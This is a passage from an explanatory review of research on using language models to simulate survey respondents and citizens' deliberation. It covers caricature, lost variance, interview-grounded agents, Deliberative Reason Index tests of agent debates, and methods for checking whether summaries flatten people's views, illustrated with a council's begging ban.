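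*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested the second task on recent models. Each persona had the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real respondent to one of three US surveys. The table compares the simulated respondents with the real ones, and a value of 1 means they match. Ranges show the spread across surveys.

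| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |

All three models exaggerated both the differences between the parties and the similarities among each party's supporters. Real people's opinions are less closely related. For example, someone's view of climate policy is a poor predictor of their view of health care for veterans, yet the personas followed the party line on both. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model, did worst on every measure. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, and the researchers tested it on only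 one survey.

Making the answers more random doesn't solve this. Raising the temperature, telling the model to be less stereotypical or adding an invented life story weakened the links between issues, but mainly by making each persona erratic. When the researchers put the same questions to Qwen's personas twice, the answers were only 33 to 59% as consistent as those of real people asked again after ten days.

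Some of the exaggeration comes from the way researchers turn survey answers into prompts. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from a 2020 election survey in which people rated groups from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 or less became a line such as "You hate Donald Trump", and a rating of 90 or more became a line beginning "You love". The gap between the personas' warmth towards their own party and towards the other matched the survey when the prompts left out these lines, but was 15 points wider when they included them.

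Even with the lines removed, every Democratic persona still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. Those judgements softened only when the researchers also removed the party label, but by then the gap in warmth was smaller than in the survey. No version of the persona matched people on every measure. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is *salience*. A survey records where people stand on a subject but often not how much they care about it, while a model treats each line of the prompt as an instruction to act on. Most of the figures they report come from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but newer models gave similar results.

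Models can exaggerate style as well as opinion. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), a DeepSeek model posting in the role of real users used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as those users did in their own replies. Such posts are *caricatures*, which exaggerate traits thought typical of a group.

### What personas get right

Persona prompts became popular because early results were good. *Out of One, Many* (2022) used GPT-3 to simulate survey respondents, a method now known as *silicon sampling*. Its main result, as Chuyao Wang describes it in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), was that when GPT-3 was given the backgrounds of real US respondents, its answers to some political questions showed patterns of correlation like theirs. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), a model given only the sample's demographic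 make-up came very close to the real split between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the 2020 election survey.

According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 also predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives more recent figures. Its model starts from a conventional estimate and adjusts it for each group. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model, with no change counted as half right. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% when the national figure was used for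 every group. When groups differ little, a simulation can come close to the real distribution without capturing much about any of them.

These successes are useful for some purposes. A researcher deciding which of two messages to test first may need only the likely direction of an effect, but a council that wants to know what rough sleepers think needs more than that.

### How a correct average can hide lost variety

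If 100 rough sleepers rated the begging ban from 1 to 5, and fifty chose 1 and fifty chose 5, the average would be 3. A model that answered 3 a hundred times would match that average without matching any individual's rating.

Statisticians measure spread by *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. It splits into two parts:

> total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

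If a model gave everyone the true average of their group, its averages would be exactly right for the whole population and for each group. The variance between groups would also be correct, but the variance within groups would be zero. Michailidis and colleagues cite a less extreme case from Bisbee and colleagues, in which simulated Americans resembled real ones on average, but simulated Democrats and Republicans were each too partisan.

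Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both parts in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes of one respondent to a survey of 28 European countries. They then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions, given as each persona, with the respondent's own answers. In the table, the total variance of the human answers is set to 100. The models' remaining variance is a rough calculation from the published shares.

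| Source | Variance the persona explains | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | about 27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | about 17 |

Most of the spread in Gemini's answers lay between different kinds of people, while among real Europeans most of it lay between people of the same kind. Anyone who checked only the overall spread would probably have missed this, because Gemini's total of about 89 was almost the same as the human one. In Gemini's answers, the kind of person someone was largely determined their views, although the personas included personal values as well as demographic details.

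Gemini's answers largely failed to reflect the individuals it was imitating. They had a correlation of 0.59 with the typical answer for each profile, compared with 0.44 for the real people with those profiles. Their correlation with the answers of the particular person behind the persona was only 0.28. Repeated runs added just 12% of the variation that people show around the typical answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a more extreme case, in which a model gave the same answer to all 200 separate requests, although the correct split was 70/30.

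A group's typical answer is often the best single guess a model can make about an unfamiliar member. If 70% of the group supports a ban, guessing "support" for every member will be right more often than guessing "oppose" for some of them at random. But it is a mistake to treat a collection of these guesses as a sample of people, because it will show 100% support.

A simulated group can give the right spread of answers to every question without containing realistic people. Half the residents might want a ban and half might want a bigger shelter, but the council needs to know whether these are the same residents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of 100 answers. They measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one. They then took the distance that 95% of people fell within and divided it by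 the same distance among real people. A score of 1 means the simulated group covers real people as well as another human sample would.

Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one US survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on another, where lower scores are better. A simple method that drew each answer separately from the real distribution scored 1.16 and 1.25. This method had the advantage of using the real answers, which the models did not use. But it ignores any connection between a person's opinions, and the models still did not beat it under the main settings.

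### Agents built from long interviews

Models might portray people more accurately if given more than a few attributes. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants also completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview and survey responses, then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person. The researchers withheld the participants' own answers to the questions being tested.

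| Basis for the answer | Matches the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from demographic details was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews added nine percentage points of accuracy, and only part of that gain came from people stating the answer outright. The transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for about another four in ten. A fifth of the transcript was enough to reach 67.1% accuracy.

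An earlier version of this study produced a widely repeated figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the agents' accuracy divided by people's own consistency over two weeks, not the share of answers that matched. On that scale, the newer interview agents would score 87%, but always choosing the most common answer would already score 75%.

The richer material also restored some of the missing variety. The spread of answers was 70% of the human level with demographic details alone and 87% with interviews and surveys. Agents given only demographic details agreed with a generic simulated person more often (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). For agents given interviews and surveys, those figures were 64% and 73%. The average correlation between opinions and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, still above the 0.26 found in people. The extra detail did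 not improve predictions of how people would act in games played for real money.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues used a language model to build "digital twins" of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 when the model had only demographic details. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

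Detail about a person seems to help a model most when it bears on the question, which would make the two results less contradictory than they look. Park and colleagues tested questions about family, religion and politics after interviews that often touched on those subjects. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, such as the use of algorithms in hiring, and 500 answers about personality and economic choices may reveal little about a person's views on those. They also relied mainly on GPT-4.1, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

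This limits what such agents could do for the council. An interview with a rough sleeper about life on the street might support a good guess about how that person would see a later proposal for fines. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and experiments, and they recommend the method when a simulation will serve many purposes. A council with a single question about begging could ask it during the interview.

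## Discussions among simulated people

Besides questioning simulated residents one by one, a council could have them debate the begging ban, as members of a citizens' assembly would. It could then read the transcript and see how they rank the options. Flechtner lists several published proposals of this kind, including simulations of whole assemblies and agents that act as "digital representatives" of citizens.

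A debate among stereotyped or uniform personas would have the same faults. Even good personas might exchange polite arguments without working out how those arguments bear on the choice. Researchers have looked for this problem in groups of language models using the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which was first developed for human assemblies.

### How the DRI works

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) used the DRI to study 19 human forums. Participants complete the same survey before and after their discussion. They rate or sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and then rank a small set of options. For the Bloomfield Track, the Australian rainforest road, one statement was that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, and another was that the track gave quick access to remote areas. The five options ranged from closing the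 road to paving it.

A group can score well even if its members disagree, as long as people who differ on the considerations differ about as much on the options. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each pair of people, calculate the correlation between their ratings of the considerations. The DRI uses the *Spearman correlation*, which compares the order of two sets of answers. It is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed.
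2. Do the same for their rankings of the options.
3. Find the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.
4. Combine the gaps for all pairs:

> DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × sum of the gaps

Suppose three residents have rated statements about begging and ranked four options.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
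| A and C | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4.

A and C tend to disagree about both the considerations and the options, so their gap is small and they raise the score. A and B lower it because they see the issue in much the same way but rank the options quite differently. One of them may not have worked out what their shared concerns imply, or the survey may have left out something that divides them, such as whether they expect the shelter to open on time. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, warns that missing statements can distort the score in this way.

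Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit*, the source of the formula, gives its range as −1 to 1, but scores can fall below −1 because the gap between a pair's two correlations can exceed 1. If two people rate the considerations in the same order but rank the options in opposite orders, their correlations are 1 and −1, so the gap is 2 and the DRI is 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Larger groups can't reach −3, but five people who agreed on every consideration would score −1.4 if three of them ranked the options one way and two the opposite way. This hardly matters in practice, since Niemeyer and colleagues report that scores usually fall between 0 and 1.

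Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on options along the other, and measure the shortest distance to the diagonal where the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by √2, so A and B's gap of 0.6 becomes 0.42. *deliberr*, a software package for calculating the DRI (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), offers an "original" and an "adjusted" version of the formula and uses the adjusted one by default. Scores from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

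### How discussion changes people's scores

The DRI of the citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track rose from −0.07 to 0.49. At the start, jurors agreed on many considerations but not on what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by both environmental and development interests for this mismatch, because the claims had kept people from connecting their shared concerns with the options.

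The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average. The gains were largest in forums that began with group-building activities, especially when participants wrote their own discussion rules. In one study, on begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden, the DRI rose in both groups that held discussions but not in a control group that only completed the surveys.

A higher DRI doesn't prove that people reasoned together, because it would also rise if social pressure made them agree on both the considerations and the options. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that participants answered in private, and that pairs who still disagreed about both also moved closer to the diagonal.

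If five copies of a language model gave identical answers, they would score a perfect 1 on the DRI without any discussion. The index can therefore be misleading for a group of agents unless researchers also measure how much the agents differ.

### Polite discussions and small gains

Flechtner tested 11 line-ups of models on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Nine line-ups used a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, for all five agents, and two mixed models from different companies. Each line-up completed three versions of the experiment five times per topic, for a total of 1,980 runs.

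In one version, the agents completed the survey twice with no discussion in between. In the other two, they talked for two rounds, with either a short instruction to deliberate or a detailed one. The detailed instruction was to give reasons, consider the common good, engage with others' arguments and not "seek premature consensus". The table compares the agents with people. The agents' figure for discussion quality covers both instructions, and their other figures cover only the detailed one.

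| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

Software called AQuA rated the quality of the discussions by looking for features such as justification and respect. The agents scored about as well as people. The difference was not statistically significant and was a tenth of a standard deviation of the human scores. The human discussions came from Europolis, a Europe-wide event on other topics, so the scores compare only how agents and people debate in general.

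The transcripts show why such a score can mislead. Agents acknowledged each other's points, listed considerations on both sides and built elaborate policy frameworks together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. In a debate on begging, one agent might add street wardens to the plan and the next a youth programme, without any agent insisting that banning begging without providing a shelter would be worse than not banning it.

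It is less clear whether the agents' small gain in DRI is real. Flechtner writes that it is not significant after correction for multiple tests "at the topic level", but the paper's table gives a corrected p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which reports the same experiment, calls the improvement "small but reliable" and adds the same caveat about correction.

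These statements probably refer to different tests. The p-value is for all 12 topics together, while the effects on individual topics are not significant after correction. The 95% confidence interval in the table, −0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. Flechtner calculated it by resampling the topics, so it reflects how much the result might vary with a different set of topics. The detailed prompt probably raised the average on these 12 topics, but it might not do so on others. With the short prompt, the gain was smaller and not significant on either test.

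The agents gained about 30% as much as people did, but this comparison is also uncertain. The confidence interval for people (0.026 to 0.196) overlaps with the agents' interval. The agents' gain is also relative to the runs without discussion, whereas the human figure appears to be a before-and-after change.

Results varied widely between topics. The agents' DRI rose most, by about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on Swiss healthcare and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models do better on practical questions than on ethically contested ones. The Uppsala result counts against the council's plan, since people discussing the same subject improved, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one topic.

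### Agents that start out alike

Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' answers across the whole survey. The agents started with about a third of the human diversity. Part of the gap comes from the design, because five copies of one model with the same instructions, run at a temperature of 0, are likely to give similar answers. Groups that mixed models from different companies are a fairer test, and they still started at only about 9.5, half the human level.

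During discussion, the diversity of people's answers fell by about 6%, while the diversity of the agents' answers rose by about 4%. Flechtner treats this reversal as a major finding, but both changes are small. Agents that begin with nearly the same answers also have little room to converge, and almost any uneven change will push them apart. The runs without discussion could show how far agents drift by chance, but *The Deliberative Deficit* doesn't report how much diversity changed in those runs.

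The second survey may also have limited how much the agents changed their answers. It showed each agent the transcript and its earlier ratings and rankings, and asked it to update them. An agent could easily copy most of its old answers, which would make any discussion seem to have little effect.

### Giving the agents different views

If agents gain little because they start out alike, giving them different views should help. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 discussions, covering three topics and two models. For each topic, software sorted the survey answers of real assembly members into five clusters, using only their considerations. A language model then wrote a short profile of each cluster's outlook, and each of the five agents received one.

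Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The DRI did not improve.

| Change after discussion | People | Agents with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| Agreement on options | +0.104 | −0.008 |
| DRI | +0.099 | −0.058 |

The first two human figures cover the pilot's three topics, and the third covers all 12. Among the agents, only the change in agreement on considerations was significant (p = 0.039). Their agreement about what mattered increased almost as much as people's did, but they came to agree no more about what to do. In the begging debate, for example, an opponent of the ban might accept that children feel frightened, and a supporter might accept that rough sleepers have nowhere to go, but both would still rank the options as before.

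The results show only that the agents' considerations changed and their preferences did not. Flechtner infers that the agents adjusted their considerations to match their preferences, but the figures don't support this. If each agent had done so, the gaps between the two kinds of agreement should have narrowed and the DRI should have risen.

The prompts offer a simpler explanation. Each agent's prompt included the instruction to "adopt this viewpoint consistently", in the survey as well as in the discussion. Flechtner left preferences out of the clustering so that the agents would work out their own, but the profiles were required to state which policies each perspective would support or oppose. An agent might therefore keep its ranking of the options because its profile had largely determined it. Each profile was built from only five considerations, which left the agents freer to change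 their ratings of the others.

The profiles also exaggerated the differences between people. Each used the five considerations on which a cluster differed most from the average, and the instructions labelled these "very high" or "very low". In one published example, a "very high" rating was just 0.64 standard deviations above the average. On the energy topic, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each supplied one agent, so one person's outlook counted as much as that of 14 others. A better test would use real individuals, include their doubts, and let the agents change their minds.

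### Facts that agents stop mentioning

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news issues. This method can show which reasons disappear during a discussion, which survey scores can't. GPT-5 broke the background to each case into separate facts and marked those whose omission could change someone's judgement. People who checked these labels agreed with about 77% of them.

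Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then talked for three rounds. The researchers used a language model to check which of the important facts still appeared in at least one agent's message in the last round. The ranges below cover three arrangements, which differed in which agents received each other's messages.

| Model | Important facts lost, moral disputes | Important facts lost, news issues |
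|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54–65% | 68–73% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22–23% | 28–30% |

The agents' positions converged while these facts disappeared, and their final positions stayed close to what the underlying model tended to favour. If simulated residents behaved the same way, one of them might begin by pointing out that the shelter won't open until spring, and by the third round they might all agree on "adequate support for vulnerable people". Anyone who read only their conclusion would miss the delay, the fact the conditional supporter of the ban cares about most.

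A fact counts as "lost" here if no agent mentioned it in the last round. An agent may have taken a fact into account without restating it, and people don't repeat every fact each time they speak either. Wan and colleagues compared the variety of the agents' positions with that in real online discussions, but the figures for lost facts have no human baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is peculiar to machines. The large difference between GPT-4.1 and the two newer models suggests that the problem depends heavily on the model.

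Wan and colleagues found that their agents' views converged, while Flechtner found that agents' views diverged slightly. These results are compatible because Wan and colleagues gave their agents opposing positions, which left plenty of room to converge, while most of Flechtner's agents started with similar views.

### Comparing single models with people

Kreia Umbelino and Veri tested models individually in a 2025 study that Flechtner summarises. They gave the DRI survey to 54 models and compared each model's answers with those of 526 people who had taken part in real deliberations across 24 cases. The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

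People consistently outscored 23 of the models, while the other 31 did about as well as people on average. Larger, newer and reasoning models had no clear advantage.

A model's score in this study depends on how well its answers fit those of the human group. It should agree with each person about the options roughly as much as it agrees with them about the considerations. A low score therefore means the model connects reasons with options differently from these people, but its reasoning might still make sense. A newcomer with an unusual but coherent view of begging could also score poorly.

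The people also had the advantage of deliberating before they answered, while the models had neither joined a discussion nor seen a transcript. Deliberation raised human scores by about 0.1 in the other studies. If the scales are comparable, deliberation could account for more than half of the 0.16 difference. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who had not yet deliberated.

### Should machines change as people do?

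Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Veri helped develop the DRI, co-wrote the study of 54 models and was first examiner of Flechtner's master's thesis. Flechtner and Kreia Umbelino both have addresses at the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau, whose project *Triage against the Machine* tests models with the DRI. *The Deliberative Deficit*, *Can LLMs deliberate?* and *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (2026) draw on the same 1,980 runs, so they count as one experiment. Wan and colleagues separately support the worry that agreement can hide losses, but they didn't use the DRI.

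The agents also had just two rounds of discussion, while participants in a real assembly typically have a day or more, with facilitators and balanced information. Niemeyer and colleagues found no benefit from extra days, so more rounds might not help the agents either. Letting the agents write their own ground rules would be a more promising experiment, given how much group-building helped people. Newer models might also do better, and a temperature above 0 might let the agents explore more of the options.

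Other experiments have found clear benefits from discussion among models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed estimates, forecasts, expert evaluations and signs of hidden malicious behaviour. Discussion improved their collective judgement more than combining their separate answers did, and the individual models improved too. These tasks had outcomes or verdicts to check against. The begging ban has no such check, so success on these tasks doesn't show that the agents discussing the ban weighed the residents' reasons well. The study suggests that mixing models from different companies is worthwhile, although Flechtner's mixed groups were much less diverse than people.

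Whether agents should be judged by how closely they match the way people change their minds depends on what the simulation is for. If the council wants to predict what an assembly of residents would decide, its agents should change their minds roughly as residents do, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that. If the council only wants a list of objections to prepare for, it doesn't matter whether the agents' DRI rises, because an objection can be useful even if the agent that raised it never changed its ranking.

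Whether answers move closer together is a doubtful standard in either case. People can reach meta-consensus and still disagree, so a good discussion need not bring their answers closer. If five similar agents discovered a real difference between them, the resulting rise in diversity would be an improvement. Flechtner presents the three measures as minimum conditions for claiming that a group deliberates, but the case for requiring convergence is much weaker than the case for requiring different views at the start.

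The council could check its simulation against a real assembly. Before the residents met, the council would record how the agents ranked the options after their simulated debate, and which considerations they predicted would matter most. It could then compare these with the residents' answers before and after their meeting. If the agents predicted the residents' final rankings no better than the residents' first survey did, the simulated debate would have added nothing to the forecast.

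## How to tell whether a text has flattened a view

A council that has residents' original letters can compare them line by line with a model's summary. If it can reach the residents, it can ask whether they recognise their views in the summary or in a simulated letter. If it has only the model's output, it can look for repetition, exaggeration and missing connections between ideas, but it can't find out whether the output is accurate.

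### Checking a summary against its source

The most direct test splits the source into claims, conditions, reasons and doubts, then looks for each one in the summary. Suppose a model summarises the resident's letter about begging like this:

> The resident supports a ban on begging near schools but not a town-wide ban, which would punish people for being poor. The resident says gangs organise the begging.

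| Part of the letter | Kind | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban near the schools | Claim | Kept |
| Only if the shelter places open first | Condition | Missing |
| Opposes a town-wide ban | Claim | Kept |
| It would punish people for being poor | Reason | Kept |
| Some neighbours say gangs organise the begging | Report | Changed |
| Doesn't know whether that's true | Doubt | Missing |

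Three of the six parts survive, so recall is 0.5. The checker should also compare each claim in the summary with the letter. The letter supports only two of the summary's four claims, the opposition to a town-wide ban and the reason for it, so precision is also 0.5. The other two claims are unsupported because the resident never backed a ban without the shelter, and it was the neighbours who blamed gangs.

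Counting the parts a summary keeps can rank summaries in the wrong order. A summary that dropped only the condition would keep five of the six parts and score higher than one that dropped both remarks about gangs, which would keep four. But the first summary would mislead a councillor deciding when the ban should start. The checker can avoid this by deciding, before reading the summary, which parts would change the decision, and failing any summary that drops one of them.

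Splitting the letter into claims can itself flatten it. If software turns the first sentence into the claim "The resident supports a ban near the schools", the condition is lost before the checking starts. Emphasis is even harder to check this way, because a summary could spend three sentences on gangs, mention the shelter in its last few words and still get full marks.

### Asking the people who hold the view

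The resident would probably notice the missing condition at once. Researchers often ask people to rate how well a text represents them, and DeliberationJudge was trained on such ratings. But people may rate a text highly just because they like it.

For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Participants answered several questions about each answer, including whether it was fair, summarised the issue and included their own view, and whether they approved of it. Ratings on all the questions were strongly correlated, which Stray and colleagues interpret as a sign that they measure one stable attitude, politically motivated approval. That suits their aim of finding answers both sides accept, but it makes the inclusion rating a poor way to detect flattening. A resident who liked the tone of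 a summary might say it included their view without checking for the shelter.

About 8% of the participants' ratings were very low overall, and the written complaints that came with them included oversimplifying the problem, ignoring context and repeating generic talking points. But some people rejected an answer because it included their opponents' views. One participant disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because there "are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

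### Can judges tell an adherent from an imitator?

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test* in 2011 to check whether someone can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do, according to the EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*. In the usual version, judges read statements by real supporters and by pretenders and guess which are which. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, used it to measure open-mindedness among 1,200 people on opposite sides of three contested topics in the UK.

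People can be quite good at imitating political views they don't hold. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which partisans wrote 100-word statements explaining why they were Democrats or Republicans, with some pretending to belong to the other party. Both sides produced convincing imitations, and Democrats could not tell real Democrats from pretenders. A model that passed a test this short would only have matched ordinary people.

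Tests of models have mostly measured something slightly different from whether a text flattens a view. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had models answer questions from a British political debate programme in the role of people who had appeared on it. A cross-section of the British public judged the imitations more authentic and more relevant than the real answers. Judges who find an imitation more authentic than the original are probably comparing it with what they expect the person to say. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a human or a model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. This result doesn't show whether models understand the views they describe, because a text can be obviously machine-written and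 still state a view accurately.

Anthropic wants its model Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, meaning that supporters of a position would accept Claude's account of it as their own. But the evaluation in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader instead of supporters of each position. A model responds to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses in each pair are equally helpful and detailed, so two equally shallow essays could do well. Sonnet 4.5 gave its own responses a score of 94%.

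Even with the right judges, the ideological Turing test favours typical answers. Most supporters of a begging ban want it now, so they might well think the resident who insists on the shelter is only pretending to support the ban. The judges also assess each text separately. A model could write the same convincing letter a hundred times and pass every time, even though real supporters disagree with one another.

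### How many reasonable views does an answer cover?

When someone asks a chatbot whether towns should ban begging, a good answer might set out several views. Researchers call this *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure it with a score that they average over many questions:

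> coverage = reasonable views the answer represents ÷ all reasonable views on the question

For example, they found six views on gun control. An answer representing only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If 61% of people held one of those two views and 5% held the other, the answer's score weighted by popularity would be 0.66.

To find the views, the researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, who each answered three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own opinion, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. Software then grouped people who had voted alike. Grouping people by votes has an advantage over grouping letters by their embeddings, because two people whose letters differ only in an "only if" may vote differently on a statement about the shelter. A model's answer counted as covering a group's view if the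 group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. An answer that satisfied just one group per question would have scored 0.17, which implies about six groups per question, so the models typically satisfied between two and three of them. When the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models had covered it, the score was still only 0.69. On the weighted version, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than a hypothetical answer that satisfied just the largest group.

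These scores could be low even if the answers included every view, because someone whose opinion gets one paragraph out of six might not feel "mostly represented". A perfect score may therefore be impossible in practice. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the question for this reason when it used the benchmark with a model as the judge. The judge checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. This standard is easier to meet, so the scores can't be compared with the original ones.

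A model can also raise its coverage by padding its list of views. If people hold six views and the model lists 20, including all six, its coverage is perfect even though people hold only 30% of the views it lists. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting *validity*, the share of listed views that people hold, alongside coverage. It adds that both figures depend on who proposed the reference views and who decided which were reasonable.

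*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. The method splits the comments into single claims, groups them and checks whether a model's answer covers each group. Coverage fell when users revealed their own beliefs. A peer reviewer objected that the method treats rare and popular opinions largely alike, and that Reddit's users are not typical of the public. Reviewers also asked for human checks of the matching. Mundada and colleagues replied that they had done these and that the findings held.

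None of these scores requires an answer to indicate how common a view is or which reasons matter most to its holders. Even the weighted score only rewards including the popular views. On gun control, an answer with six paragraphs of equal length could get full marks while leaving readers to assume that the 5% view is as popular as the 61% one.

### Measuring variety without a source

A council with a hundred simulated letters and no real ones can at least check how much the simulated letters differ from each other. The simplest measure is *average pairwise distance*. Software uses embeddings to score the similarity of every pair of letters, subtracts each score from 1 and averages the results. If all the letters have the same meaning, the average is 0.

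Very different sets of letters can have this same average. Suppose any two letters are either identical or completely unlike. A set with 50 copies of one letter and 50 of another has an average distance of about 0.5, and so does a set with 71 copies of one letter and 29 letters that are all different.

The *Vendi score* separates the two cases by estimating how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. The software puts the similarities between all the texts in a square table, divides every entry by the number of texts and calculates the table's *eigenvalues*. These are numbers that add up to 1 and, in this simplified case, equal each distinct letter's share of the set. The score is:

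> Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Here λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, and eigenvalues of zero add nothing. Four texts made up of two different texts, each appearing twice, with no similarity between the two, have two nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5 each, so they score exp(log 2) = 2. The set with 50 copies of each letter also scores 2, while the set with 71 copies of one letter scores about 4.8. Letters expressing the town's three views in their true proportions of 60, 25 and 15% would score 2.6. After the sharpening that squares those proportions, the score would fall to 1.8.

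Any two real texts are somewhat similar, which narrows the range of scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and two such texts would have a Vendi score of only 1.5. Different wording can also raise the score when the idea stays the same. Sixty rewordings of the claim that begging frightens children would score higher than sixty copies of one sentence, even though they all give the same reason.

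Answers can also vary little without leaving any views out. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, re-examined the drop in variety after alignment. They concluded that it was largely due to better quality control and to longer answers that combine what used to be spread across several. If ten answers each set out all three views on begging in the same words, the Vendi score would be 1, but every reader would see all three views.

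A score is easier to interpret when compared with a score for human texts. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a study in which Majer and colleagues compared book reviews written by models with the same number written by people. Without a comparison like this, the council couldn't tell whether 1.8 was too low or its residents mostly agreed.

### The caricature measure and its successors

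*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents an early test for caricature that also needs no human text. To test letters about bus fares from a simulated rough sleeper, a council would generate three sets of letters: from a rough sleeper about bus fares, from "a person" about bus fares, and from a rough sleeper with no set topic.

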